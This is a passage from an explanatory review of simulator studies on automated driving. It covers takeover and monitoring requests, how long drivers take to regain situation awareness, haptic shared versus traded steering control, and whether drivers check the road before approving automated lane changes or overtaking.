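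The experiment also found that drivers got closer to the car in front when the automation was on, with an average shortest gap of 1.60 seconds, compared with 2.54 seconds in manual driving. But the automation followed at two seconds, and manual drivers must have started farther back, because even their shortest gap averaged more than that. More than half of the difference was probably there before anyone braked. Freezing the simulation just before the car in front braked and asking drivers what they expected to happen would have tested awareness more directly.

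### Watching the road, with and without an alarm

In *Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving*, Gallouin, Wang and colleagues (2022) varied how engaged drivers were and, for those watching the road, whether they received a takeover request. Forty people aged 20 to 43 each went through 16 emergencies in a static simulator in France. The car drove itself at 90 km/h for a few minutes until a critical situation arose, with an average time budget of 4.2 seconds. Each condition had about 160 trials.

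| Before the emergency, the driver | Takeover request | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Watched the road | No | 48 |
| Watched the road | Yes | 24 |
| Played a fast word game on a touchpad | Yes | 27 |
| Lay back with eyes closed | Yes | 40 |

Drivers who were watching and also got a request responded after 1.01 seconds on average, significantly faster than drivers in every other condition. The reclining drivers averaged 1.41 seconds. Gallouin and colleagues write in their abstract that the reclining drivers were slower than everyone else, but in their discussion they report no significant difference between the reclining drivers and the game players.

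The collision counts are more revealing. Among drivers who were watching the road, those who got a takeover request crashed half as often as those who didn't, a difference of 24 collisions. Among drivers who got a request, those who had been watching the road crashed almost as often as those who had been playing a game, a difference of three. In this experiment the request mattered far more than watching the road, and an experimenter can add the information it gives to almost any role. Gallouin and colleagues don't report a significance test for the collision counts, but the larger difference is harder to attribute to chance.

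It is less clear why the unwarned drivers did so badly. Those who crashed had responded significantly later than the drivers who crashed in the other conditions, which suggests that they noticed the problem too late. They may have been looking elsewhere, or looking at the hazard without recognizing it, but Gallouin and colleagues had not yet analyzed the eye data. Participants had an advantage over drivers on the road, because every drive ended in an emergency within minutes and they must soon have learned to expect one.

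For the reclining drivers, closed eyes are only one possible cause, because their seats were also tilted back by 40 degrees and their hands had farther to travel. Testing upright drivers with closed eyes, or reclining drivers watching the road, would have separated the two causes.

### Asking drivers to watch first

A monitoring request is a prompt for the driver to watch the road while the automation keeps driving, before any takeover is necessary. It temporarily turns a Level 3 car into a Level 2 car, because the driver has to monitor the road. The car can issue the request based on a map and its own position, without waiting for its sensors to detect a hazard, so the request can come well before a place where trouble is likely, such as a pedestrian crossing or roadworks.

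*Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared a monitoring request followed by a takeover request with a takeover request alone, using data from 38 drivers in a static simulator in Munich. The drivers played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet as the car approached a series of zebra crossings. In one drive, a voice said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each crossing, and a takeover request followed seven seconds later if pedestrians stepped out. In the other drive, drivers got only the takeover request, five seconds before the car would have hit someone.

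| | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the takeover request came | 61 of 68 cases | 15 of 67 cases |
| First hand on the wheel | 0.38 s before the takeover request | 2.64 s after it |
| Start of braking | 1.86 s after the takeover request | 2.30 s after it |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |

With the monitoring request, drivers put their hands on the wheel three seconds earlier but a foot on the brake only 0.44 seconds earlier. Without it, they started braking, on average, before they had a hand on the wheel, so reaching for the wheel can't have delayed their braking. Still, Lu and colleagues calculate that braking hard for an extra 0.44 seconds takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed. Drivers braked needlessly at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians. They also reported a lower workload and more confidence in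 the system with the request, and 31 of the 38 preferred having it.

Monitoring the road may not explain all of the benefit, because drivers had 12 seconds' notice in total with the monitoring request and only five without it. Testing a takeover request given 12 seconds ahead would show how much of the benefit came from the extra time, although a real car often wouldn't know that early that the driver needed to take over.

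In a final drive, drivers received the monitoring request but no takeover request. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians while looking at the road with their hands on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had relied on getting a takeover request.

Frequent requests may also lose some of their effect. In *Compliance with monitoring requests* (2019), drivers looked up every time, so a system that measured only glances would have missed a decline in how they prepared their hands and feet. They prepared less after a request that had ended without a takeover, and more after one that had ended in a takeover.

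### Five commutes in Nottingham

Most of these experiments involve a single visit, when the automation is still new to people. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) had 49 drivers make the same half-hour simulated commute on five consecutive days at the University of Nottingham. For about 20 minutes, the car drove itself on a dual carriageway, and people could use whatever they had brought with them. They normally got 60 seconds' notice to prepare, then a further request ten seconds before they took back control. On the fourth day, bad weather forced an emergency takeover with ten seconds' notice.

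Trust was high from the start, at 5.4 out of 7, and was significantly higher on days three to five than on day two. The emergency did not lower it. Drivers also came to rely more on the automation, looking at the road for roughly a third of the automated drive on Monday but less than a fifth by Friday.

Over the same week, drivers looked at the road less, but their own SART ratings of how well they understood the situation rose, apart from a dip after the emergency. Large and colleagues think the drivers had become familiar with the automated car rather than more aware of the traffic, which is a good reason not to use SART alone.

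On day one, the cars drifted an average of more than two meters to the left after the takeover, into the next lane, and had not recovered after ten seconds. On days two and three, drivers needed about eight seconds to get back into their lane, and on days four and five they stayed in it. They steered most steadily after the emergency, perhaps because the alarm had made them more alert. Practice may also explain this, since the emergency always came on day four, after three days of using the simulator's steering. Drifting also doesn't prove that drivers were unaware of the traffic, because a driver can know where the other cars are and still misjudge the steering.

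The researchers also tested two kinds of handover advice. Half the drivers were simply told to resume control, while the others were first advised to check for hazards. During the emergency, 36% of the drivers advised to check for hazards checked their side mirrors. Of the others, 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. The drivers advised to check also had a countdown timer, so the advice may not explain the whole difference. The paper's abstract links the advice to steadier steering, but its discussion says the extra checks did not necessarily lead to better driving.

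Some drivers had also seen a display of the car's sensor status throughout the drive. In the emergency, these drivers had their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the others, but they did not check their mirrors more often.

### How long awareness takes to return

Drivers quickly look up and put their hands back on the wheel. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked away from their non-driving task after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about three. The mean takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection of studies, 2.72 seconds, falls in the same range.

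Drivers take longer to become aware of the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter showed clips that lasted 1 to 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars.

| What viewers reported | When longer clips stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | About 3 s |
| How many cars there were | About 7 s |
| Where the cars were | About 12 s |
| Which cars were faster or slower than their own | Still improving at 20 s |

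Viewers grasp the cars' speeds last because they have to find the cars before they can follow them and work out speed from changes in the scene. The eye data fit this explanation because viewers looked about equally at the road and the mirrors in the first few seconds, and later looked mostly at the road ahead.

These times could be too short or too long for real takeovers. The viewers were young, came from an engineering university, were not playing a game beforehand and knew that a test was coming, all of which would help them. But they had to remember every car, including cars behind them that a driver could often ignore.

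Experiments with hazards give similar times. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), drivers did a task inside the car for more than a minute without looking at the road, then resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those given four seconds. According to Lu, Coster and de Winter, drivers needed at least eight seconds to do as well as if they had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) give about seven seconds as the usual figure for visually distracted drivers. Some estimates are much longer. In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang studied freeway exits in an online experiment with 31 people. They concluded that awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice,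 according to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024).

A driver who looks up half a second after the takeover request and acts at 2.7 seconds has seen the road for little more than two seconds. That may be enough to notice a stopped van and brake behind it. To pass the van, the driver also has to judge the speed of an approaching truck, and in the laboratory, people's speed judgments were still improving after 12 seconds of only watching.

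## What happens when driver and automation share the steering wheel?

After a takeover request, drivers may need ten seconds or more to understand the traffic around them. Haptic shared control, in which the driver and a motor turn the same wheel, is meant to avoid this delay because the driver never stops steering. Its supporters expect drivers to notice the automation's mistakes sooner because they can feel it through their hands. Critics reply that the driver and the motor will interfere with each other.

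### Two torques on one wheel

A torque is a turning force, measured in newton meters (N m). A 100-gram weight hanging from the side of an ordinary steering wheel produces about 0.2 N m. In haptic shared control, an electric motor applies one torque to the wheel and the driver's hands apply another:

total torque on the wheel = driver's torque + automation's torque

When driver and automation share the steering wheel, their combined torque determines how the car steers. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which presents a system for teaching advanced driving skills, describes the process as a loop. The automation calculates the steering angle that its path requires, compares it with the actual angle and applies a torque to reduce the difference. The driver feels this torque and pushes with it or against it, which changes the angle, and the automation calculates again. The assistance can range from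 none, where the driver steers alone, to a maximum at which the motor cancels out the driver's push.

Suppose the car on the country road plans to stay behind the stopped van, so it tries to keep the wheel straight. The motor pushes back with 0.1 N m for every degree the wheel turns away from straight. (This example ignores resistance from the tires.) To pass the van, the driver wants to turn the wheel 15 degrees to the left, which requires holding 1.5 N m against the motor. If the driver applies only 0.5 N m, the wheel stops at 5 degrees, where the two torques balance. If the automation had also planned to pass, the wheel would have turned almost by itself, so the driver can feel from the wheel's resistance whether the automation's plan matches their own.

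The forces that the automation applies to the steering wheel convey its current steering action, but not what it plans to do a few seconds later, according to Vreugdenhil, Barendswaard and colleagues (2019) in *Complementing Haptic Shared Control With Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*. A pull to the left, for example, shows that the car is starting to pass a van, but not where it will pull back in. One objection raised in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, a written debate by de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), is that a driver who steers exactly along the planned path may feel no force, and so can't tell by touch whether the system is on.

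### Trading the wheel instead

In traded control, either the driver or the automation steers at any given time. A full takeover is one example, but traded control does not require an alarm, because some systems return control as soon as the driver turns the wheel. The table includes one that does so when the driver applies more than 0.2 N m of torque.

| Driver's push to the left | Haptic shared control | Traded control |
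|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N m | Wheel turns 1 degree | Automation keeps control |
| 0.5 N m | Wheel turns 5 degrees | Automation lets go and the driver steers alone |
| 1.5 N m | Wheel turns 15 degrees | Automation lets go and the driver steers alone |

A traded system also needs a rule for when the automation resumes control. Suppose it resumes once the driver's torque on the wheel has stayed below 0.2 N m for a second. A driver holding the wheel straight alongside the van applies almost no torque, so the automation may resume control and steer back toward its own lane while the van is still there.

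The driver can also take over by pressing a button, as in one of the arrangements in *Who's the Boss* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's version of haptic shared control, drivers changed the balance of control by tensing or relaxing their muscles. A car can also combine sharing and trading control. For example, with a force-feedback wheel and adaptive cruise control, the driver shares the steering but trades control of the speed.

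### Tight rein and loose rein

The best-known design for shared steering is modeled on horse riding. A rider can hold the reins tightly and guide the horse closely, or loosen them and let it find its own way. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams et al., 2003) proposed this relationship as a model for vehicles, which led to a way of driving called H-Mode. With a tight rein, the automation applies weak forces and the driver mostly controls the car. With a loose rein, the automation applies much stronger forces and the driver adds only a little input in curves or to speed up.

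Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, tested both settings with ten people aged 18 to 59 in a moving simulator at the German Aerospace Center. The participants drove on a winding two-way road with a 50 km/h speed limit, using a force-feedback sidestick instead of a steering wheel. They also drove manually and with full automation, which let them release the stick. On average, they completed 35.2 search tasks on a side monitor with full automation, compared with 6.6 when driving manually.

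At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. All five drivers with full automation left the road, while all five with a loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the oncoming lane. If the arrangement had made no difference, a split this complete would happen by chance about once in 126 tries.

The position of the drivers' hands may explain the result better than their awareness does. Drivers with a loose rein were already guiding the car with the stick when the alarm sounded, while the others were free to let go of it. Flemisch's group called the data preliminary. The debate by de Winter and colleagues describes this failure as silent, but the drivers heard a warning, so the experiment tested how quickly they recovered, not whether they noticed an error by themselves.

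### Overtaking in Delft

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested silent failures in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a force-feedback steering wheel. The car traveled at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants could not use the pedals. On a 1.4-kilometer stretch of rural road, which took about 103 seconds to drive, they had to pass slower traffic by moving into the opposite lane, facing oncoming vehicles.

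After four practice drives, each participant drove once manually and then eight times with automation, four times in each mode, in random order. The automation followed a recorded path that led toward a collision with a motorcycle in every automated drive. The motorcycle's place in the traffic varied, and no warning sounded. In the traded mode, drivers took all authority from the automation by applying more than 0.2 N m of torque to the steering wheel. The automation's torque gradually returned after the driver's torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second.

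After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, covering control, responsibility, safety, trust and how well they and the car understood each other and worked together. Comparisons of these ratings between the two modes are exploratory, because the researchers had no hypotheses about which would be rated better. They did have hypotheses about how the modes would affect behavior, and the tests of those are confirmatory.

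| Measure | Haptic shared control compared with traded control | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | Confirmatory |
| Hardest push on the wheel | Weaker | Confirmatory |
| Minimum time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | Confirmatory |
| Number of interventions | Higher | Confirmatory |
| Opposing torque, steering corrections, smoothness, distance from the automation's path | No significant difference | Confirmatory |
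| Feeling of sufficient control | Higher | Exploratory |
| Understanding the car, working together | Higher | Exploratory |
| Safety and trust | Higher | Exploratory |
| Feeling that the car understood the driver | No significant difference | Exploratory |
| Feeling of responsibility | No significant difference, fairly high in both | Exploratory |

The differences in reaction time and interventions are the largest, at more than one standard deviation each, but the researchers measured both differently in the two modes. Reaction time ended when the driver's torque began to oppose the automation's in shared control, and when the driver took authority in traded control. A firm grip resists a turning wheel even before the driver has noticed anything wrong, so some of the "reactions" in shared control may have been passive. The researchers also counted each new moment of opposing torque as an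 intervention in shared control, but counted only changes of authority in traded control.

The minimum time to collision is a fairer comparison because it was defined the same way in both modes. Shared control had a modest advantage on this measure, about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03). George and colleagues do not report how many drivers hit the motorcycle.

The higher trust rating for shared control needs independent confirmation because the researchers did not correct for the number of exploratory comparisons. The statistical model also adjusted for how participants had driven, including their reaction times and interventions. The control mode itself affects this behavior, so a simple comparison of average ratings could show a larger or smaller difference in trust.

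Drivers also tended to report more trust after drives in which the car had strayed farther from the automation's path. If drivers who trusted the automation left the steering to it, we would expect more trust after drives that stayed closer to its path. Drivers may have reported more trust when the drive went well, even if it went well because of their own steering. This finding is exploratory too, and George's group warns that it may be specific to the overtaking scenario.

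### When the wheel pushes back

The researchers also tested 15 predictions linking behavior to the ratings, but the data supported only one. The more the two torques opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. The researchers calculated this conflict by multiplying the torques whenever they pointed in opposite directions and exceeded a threshold. At the van, if the driver pushed left with 1.5 N m while the automation pushed right with 1.5 N m, the conflict score would be 2.25. If both pushed in the same direction, it would be zero.

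The car in the experiment followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the driver did, so it could not understand what drivers intended. Drivers apparently felt understood when the wheel moved easily. Designers could produce that feeling by tuning the forces on the wheel, without making the automation better at predicting a driver's intentions.

In another result that went against the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control. One explanation the researchers offer is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like being in charge. The finding about conflict remains statistically significant after a standard correction for 15 tests, but the finding about reaction time does not.

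In written comments, several participants complained about the effort of readjusting after abrupt changes of control, and one found the forces in traded control more invasive. Others liked the small corrections that matched what they were already doing. Forces that opposed the driver's intention bothered people in both modes.

### What meaningful human control means here

The experiment's main purpose was to find a way to measure meaningful human control, the principle that people should keep control of an automated system, and responsibility for it, even when the system performs the task. The principle requires that the system's behavior respond to the reasons of the people concerned (tracking) and that responsibility for what the system does can be traced to at least one human (tracing).

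If the driver wants to wait behind the van and the car pulls out anyway, the car has failed to track the driver's reasons. If the car then hits the truck and the only person to hold responsible is a driver who had no realistic chance to prevent the crash, tracing becomes doubtful.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, interviewed 99 Tesla drivers and found that a car may meet the tracking condition for some actions and not for others. In all 21 comments that described braking as unsafe, the car had not done what the driver wanted, but this was also true of 7 of the 26 comments that described braking as safe. One driver felt safe because he or she kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. Feeling safe therefore doesn't prove that the automation tracks the driver's reasons.

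The Delft researchers turned the two conditions into questions for drivers. For tracking, they asked about mutual understanding and working together. They also asked whether drivers had enough control and whether they felt responsible. They did not ask about the limits the system should operate within, because those were the same in both modes.

The answers measure how much control participants felt they had, which the researchers acknowledge may differ from how much they actually had. Someone who avoids the motorcycle early has more control over the outcome than someone who swerves at the last moment, yet the late drivers felt more in control. Participants also linked their responsibility to their role, describing themselves as supervisors in traded control and as drivers who had to make corrections in shared control. One participant felt less responsible in traded control when not physically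 engaged with the wheel, and another felt less responsible in shared control when the wheel seemed to force a movement.

### Warned drivers and simple systems

Before driving, participants learned that the automation was still in development, that it might cause collisions and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely. A failure occurred in every automated drive, so after two or three drives they had good reason to expect another.

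The warning was the same in both modes, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it does limit what we can conclude from that difference. Drivers become complacent when a system nearly always works. This one made a dangerous error in every drive, so complacency had little chance to develop. George and colleagues suggest that shared control may counteract complacency, since drivers reacted sooner with it, but a rare silent failure after hours of good driving could produce a larger difference or none. The instructions may also explain why people felt responsible in both modes. The trust ratings apply to automation that participants knew was faulty.

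Both systems were deliberately simple. The traded version had no takeover request or sound, and the shared version could not adapt its path to the driver. The researchers chose versions that would feel clearly different and say that neither is state of the art. A tone at each change of control might have helped drivers who disliked the abrupt transitions, and a shared system that changed its path when the driver resisted might have caused less conflict. The results therefore compare two particular controllers, in a car where drivers could not brake, which would have been the most natural response to a motorcycle.

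### When the driver is wrong

In the Delft failures, the automation was always wrong and the driver could correct it, but a driver sharing the wheel can also spoil a correct maneuver. Joost de Winter, who argues for traded control in the debate, cites a 2020 simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues on emergency steering around a pedestrian. Traded control disconnected the steering wheel, so drivers could not interfere. With haptic shared control, a substantial number of drivers crashed even though the automation was steering correctly.

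When the researchers programmed the automation to steer into oncoming traffic, however, drivers sharing the wheel could prevent some of the collisions. To weigh this benefit against the collisions that occur under shared control when the automation steers correctly, de Winter imagines 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 990 times and dangerously 10 times. Based on the experiment's crash rates, he expects 10 collisions with automation alone, one for each dangerous error, compared with 55 under strong shared control and 228 under weak shared control.

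The 99% reliability is an assumption, although de Winter calculates that automation alone would still perform better even at 75% reliability. A more important limitation is that these are emergencies, in which the driver has very little time and the automation usually responds correctly. In the van case, the automation may lack information that the driver can see.

Shared steering can also change how people drive when nothing goes wrong. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, drivers with shared steering stayed slightly closer to the center of a narrow lane, 7.4 centimeters away on average compared with 8.7 without it. But they drove faster, at 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7, which could cancel out some of the safety benefit.

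David Abbink, an advocate of shared control, replies that drivers must remain involved for as long as they are responsible for the automation's failures. A test-track experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) gives his view some support. In both shared and traded control, the same algorithm steered the car too close to a parked vehicle. Drivers preferred shared control, where they had to push against the wheel, to traded control, where they took over and had to steer alone.

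Sebastiaan Petermeijer, the third contributor to the debate, recommends traded control where the road is simple enough for the car to request a takeover early, and shared control where the car's limits are hard to predict. This is plausible, but his performance curves for each arrangement are hypothetical. He also doubts one of Abbink's central claims, because a driver with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else.

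### Sharing the wheel during a handover

Shared control can also serve as a short transition from automation to manual driving. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) compared it with an instant transfer in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*. In a simulator, 30 drivers did a non-driving task until they had to avoid a stationary car, with a time to collision of five or seven seconds. Each driver went through ten takeovers with shared control and ten with an instant transfer.

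With shared control, drivers turned the wheel more slowly and left more distance lengthwise between themselves and the stationary car, but less room at the side when passing it. Their subjective ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that the guidance helped steady the steering but slightly hindered drivers from taking their preferred path.

How much authority the automation should keep may depend on who started the handover. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, studied 16 drivers aged 27 to 45 in a University of Leeds simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for five minutes at a time while they searched for arrows on a laptop. In one condition, a voice then asked them to take over. In the other, they started the handover themselves after completing 280 searches. They had no time limit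 and took over only the steering, because adaptive cruise control still managed the speed.

For the first 2, 7 or 15 seconds after the handover, drivers had strong lane-keeping assistance, assistance only when they were leaving the lane, or none. The researchers measured how much torque drivers applied over that time.

| Steering assistance | Automation started the handover | Driver started the handover |
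|---|---|---|
| Strong lane keeping | 100 Nm/s | 146 Nm/s |
| Lane-departure assistance or none | 87 Nm/s | 92 Nm/s |

Who started the handover made little difference when assistance was weak or absent. With strong assistance, drivers who had started it themselves pushed much harder. They had also held the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before requesting control, so they were probably ready to steer and found the motor already steering. Drivers who had responded to the voice were more willing to let the car guide them.

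That willingness had a drawback. Half of the drivers who had taken over on request held their lane less steadily when strong assistance ended and left them with full manual control. Maggi's group suspects that these drivers thought the car was still in charge. Drivers rated their authority at roughly 5 out of 7 under every arrangement, even though their steering changed with the arrangement. The trust questionnaires were inconclusive.

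Drivers who initiated the handover could also see how many searches remained, so they knew when it was coming, while the spoken request came without warning. They had been instructed to take over after 280 searches, rather than deciding spontaneously to drive. A countdown before the spoken request would have helped separate the effect of starting the handover from the effect of expecting it.

After the period of assistance, drivers had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in their blind spot. They crashed half as often after 15 seconds of assistance as after two. The simulator's single screen gave them a poor view of the other car, so the crash rates may not apply to real cars, but the result fits the slow return of awareness found in other experiments. Maggi (2022) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority*, that drivers could not cope with lane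 changes until about ten seconds after the start of a handover, whether they or the system had started it. When the system had started the handover, strong assistance helped most in the first five seconds. When the driver had started it, strong assistance did not help and sometimes caused conflict and discomfort.

### Half the control each

Driver and automation can share control without forces on the wheel. In input mixing, a computer combines the driver's commands with the automation's, and the driver learns the result from how the car moves. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) gave the two commands fixed, equal weights. If the driver turned the wheel 20 degrees and the automation commanded 10, the car would steer as if the wheel had turned 15.

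The 32 participants, aged 22 to 34, followed another car along a misty city road in a simulator at Tongji University in Shanghai, watching the road while the automation drove. The automation was a recording of an experienced driver's inputs. When a takeover request came, participants got either full control or half of it. The car ahead braked hard one second after the request in the ordinary scenario and at the same moment as the request in the urgent one.

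Minimum time to collision was significantly longer with shared control in both scenarios, although drivers generally braked later. Shared control did not significantly improve how long drivers were at risk or how severe that risk was.

| Change in minimum time to collision with shared control | Drivers | Average change in workload |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.2 s longer | 26 | +0.2 points |
| Within 0.2 s | 5 | +6.1 points |
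| More than 0.2 s shorter | 1 | +18.7 points |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that shared control overloads some drivers and that training may be necessary. The evidence linking overload to danger is thin, because only one driver did clearly worse with shared control. Workload also varied widely among the 26 who did better, so it must have risen for some of them too. The paper reports that several drivers crashed with shared control in the urgent scenario. If so, all but one of them must also have crashed, or come very close to crashing, when they took over alone.

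The driver who did worse had braked 0.8 seconds sooner with shared control, but not effectively enough. This may be partly because the system mixes the driver's input with the automation's. If the driver presses the brake fully and the automation presses it halfway, the car brakes at only three quarters of its capacity. A driver who reacts correctly in an emergency would then get less braking than they asked for, and might well find that demanding.

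The researchers also suggest that shared control suits women better, because all ten women improved. But only six participants failed to improve, and if sex made no difference, all six would still be men by chance in about one in twelve such experiments.

The two conditions also differed in what drivers heard. In one, they heard an instruction to resume "full control", and in the other they heard that shared driving was active, which may have encouraged them to wait for the car to brake. A more basic problem is that the ordinary scenario represented a fault such as a sensor failure, yet the automation kept supplying half of the steering and braking. A car that has lost its sensors may be unable to do this usefully, and shared control can help with a handover only if the automation still works well enough, as it did in the planned handovers at Leeds.

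Newer designs replace the fixed half with a share that changes during the handover. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) describes a controller that shifts authority to the driver according to how well the driver is steering and accounts for individual driving preferences. In computer simulations of a standard lane change, it followed the path more accurately and kept the car more stable than conventional transitions did. The controller has not yet been tested with people, so it is unknown whether drivers would find a wheel with changing resistance easier to handle.

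## Do drivers check the road before approving a maneuver?

With maneuver approval, the driver never touches the wheel, so driver and automation can't push against each other as they sometimes do in shared steering. The driver only approves or rejects the maneuver, and the value of that decision depends on how well they checked the road first. In experiments, drivers mostly looked ahead before approving, but many didn't check the mirrors. In the most direct test, three quarters of drivers approved an overtaking maneuver while a car was coming the other way.

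### The steps of an approval

In 2019, Walch and colleagues at Ulm University built a system in which the driver approves overtaking. When the car comes up behind a slower vehicle on a two-lane road, it slows to 70 km/h and follows 18 meters behind. The slower vehicle blocks the car's sensors, so a touchscreen next to the steering wheel shows the question "Would you like to overtake?" The car's display shows neither the oncoming lane nor the traffic behind. Before answering, the driver should check the oncoming lane, and also the mirrors in case someone behind is already pulling out.

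If the driver approves, the car signals left and moves into the oncoming lane, which takes two to three seconds. Until it gets there, either the driver or the car can cancel the maneuver. If that happens, the car drops back behind the slower vehicle and the question reappears. Once the car is in the oncoming lane, its sensors have a clear view again and it finishes the pass by itself.

With the conduct-by-wire menu, by contrast, the driver proposes the maneuver. On a motorway, for example, the driver might choose at regular intervals between changing lanes and carrying on. The driver has to stay alert the whole time, but at least has a reason for picking a lane change, whereas a driver answering the car's proposal may have been playing a game two seconds earlier.

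### What silence means

A driver who doesn't answer may be refusing, still thinking, distracted or asleep, and the designer has to choose one response for all of these cases. In the Ulm system, the car stays behind the slower vehicle, so the driver only loses time. *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving* (2024), a literature review, describes a more abrupt response in a simulator study by Peintner and colleagues. The car couldn't tell whether a pedestrian wanted to cross, and the driver had to choose between stopping and driving on. If the driver didn't choose, the car made an emergency stop. Systems that negotiate by voice also need a rule for what to do if the driver doesn't confirm in time.

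*Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (Muslim, Abe and colleagues, 2024) compared opposite defaults. The 40 participants, aged 22 to 69, sat in a moving simulator at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. The car drove itself along a highway at 60 km/h until it reached a traffic jam moving at 20 km/h. Traffic in the next lane was still flowing, with ten seconds between cars.

In the approval version, the car changed lanes only if the driver pressed a button within six seconds. In the veto version, it changed lanes after six seconds unless the driver pressed the button. Every driver tried both, along with two versions in which the car could not change lanes and they had to steer past the jam themselves.

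| | Approval version | Veto version |
|---|---|---|
| If the driver does nothing | Car stays in its lane | Car changes lanes |
| Drivers who pressed the button | 36 of 40, to approve | 15 of 40, to refuse |
| Automatic lane changes | 36 | 25 |
| Drivers who did not check the mirror first | 11 | 6 |
| Average time gap to the car in the next lane | 0.47 s | 0.55 s |

There were fewer lane changes when silence counted as approval than when it did not. Of the 15 drivers who refused, 12 then took over, and nine of those changed lanes by hand. They were evidently willing to leave the traffic jam but objected to the car deciding when. Several drivers said that six seconds was too short to decide whether to stop the lane change while faster traffic was passing.

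The behavior of the 25 drivers who let the car go ahead is harder to interpret, because they did nothing. Four participants fell asleep at some point while the car was driving. In the veto version, a sleeping driver would count as agreeing to every maneuver, whereas in the approval version the car would stay in the jam.

The mirror checks are the clearest sign in this experiment that the driver's role matters. All the drivers who changed lanes by hand first looked in the right mirror for at least two seconds. When the same people only had to press a button, almost a third of those who approved did so without looking. The rate was similar in the veto version (6 of 25), so drivers did not check more carefully when asked for explicit approval.

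These drivers had some reason not to check the road. A car that offers to change lanes has presumably checked that the lane is free, and a Level 3 user has no duty to check again. But the simulated car pulled out with an average gap of about half a second, even though the cars in that lane were ten seconds apart. Muslim and colleagues cite three seconds as the recommended gap. Gaps were larger when drivers steered themselves, averaging 1.12 seconds without a prompt and 0.83 seconds after a suggestion to change lanes. Nobody crashed, but drivers approved lane changes into tight gaps that they might have rejected if they had looked in the mirror.

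The study's abstract says that drivers trusted the approval version more than the veto version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The veto version scored significantly lower only than the two versions that left lane changes to the driver, which drivers also preferred for real-world use.

### Switching on unless someone objects

The same choice of default comes up when automation switches on. *Towards Opt-Out Permission Policies to Maximize the Use of Automated Driving* (Hock, Babel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would use automation more if it switched on by default. Opt-out defaults have raised participation in organ donation and retirement plans. Nineteen students drove in a simulator at Ulm and reached nine situations, such as traffic jams and junctions, where automation became available. For six students, it switched on after a ten-second countdown unless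 they objected. For seven, manual driving continued when the countdown ended. The other six had an activation button and no countdown.

The default made little difference to how much the students used automation. They drove 89% of the way with it when it switched itself on, 84% when the countdown defaulted to manual driving and 94% with the plain button. Almost all of them were already willing to use automation, so the experiment had little room to show an effect. Drivers in the self-activating group let the countdown run out in only 13% of cases and otherwise chose before it ended.

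Three incidents in that group are more informative than the averages. One driver was approaching the end of a traffic jam at about 100 km/h, heard that automation would start in ten seconds, thought it was already on, and had to brake hard to avoid a crash. Another was changing lanes when the automation came on and steered the car back. A third was busy working out a junction, missed the announcement and was surprised when the car took control. Drivers who don't have to press a button may not realize that something has changed. With only six people in the group, the study can't show how common such confusion would be.

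### Five seconds before an oncoming car

The 2019 study by Walch and colleagues is the most direct test of whether drivers check the road before approving a maneuver. Its 32 participants came from the university and were 24 years old on average. In a fixed simulator, they did a memory task with letters on the touchscreen until the overtaking question replaced it.

Each driver answered the question 12 times, six with each of two button versions. With the click version, one tap approved the maneuver and a second tap canceled it. With the hold version, drivers kept a finger on the button until the car reached the oncoming lane, and lifting the finger before then canceled the maneuver. Drivers met oncoming cars between questions, but never while the question was on the screen.

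On the thirteenth occasion, without warning, a car was coming toward them at 100 km/h, about 246 meters away. Half of the drivers had the click version this time and half had the hold version. Their own car was following at 70 km/h, so the two cars were approaching each other at 170 km/h, or 47.2 meters per second:

time until the cars meet = 246 m ÷ 47.2 m/s = 5.2 seconds

In the earlier trials, drivers had approved after 2.46 seconds on average. If a driver approved that quickly again, the oncoming car would be 130 meters, or 2.8 seconds, away. Changing lanes takes two to three seconds, so the driver's car would be in the oncoming lane at about the time the other car arrived. The driver only had to wait about five seconds to avoid this.

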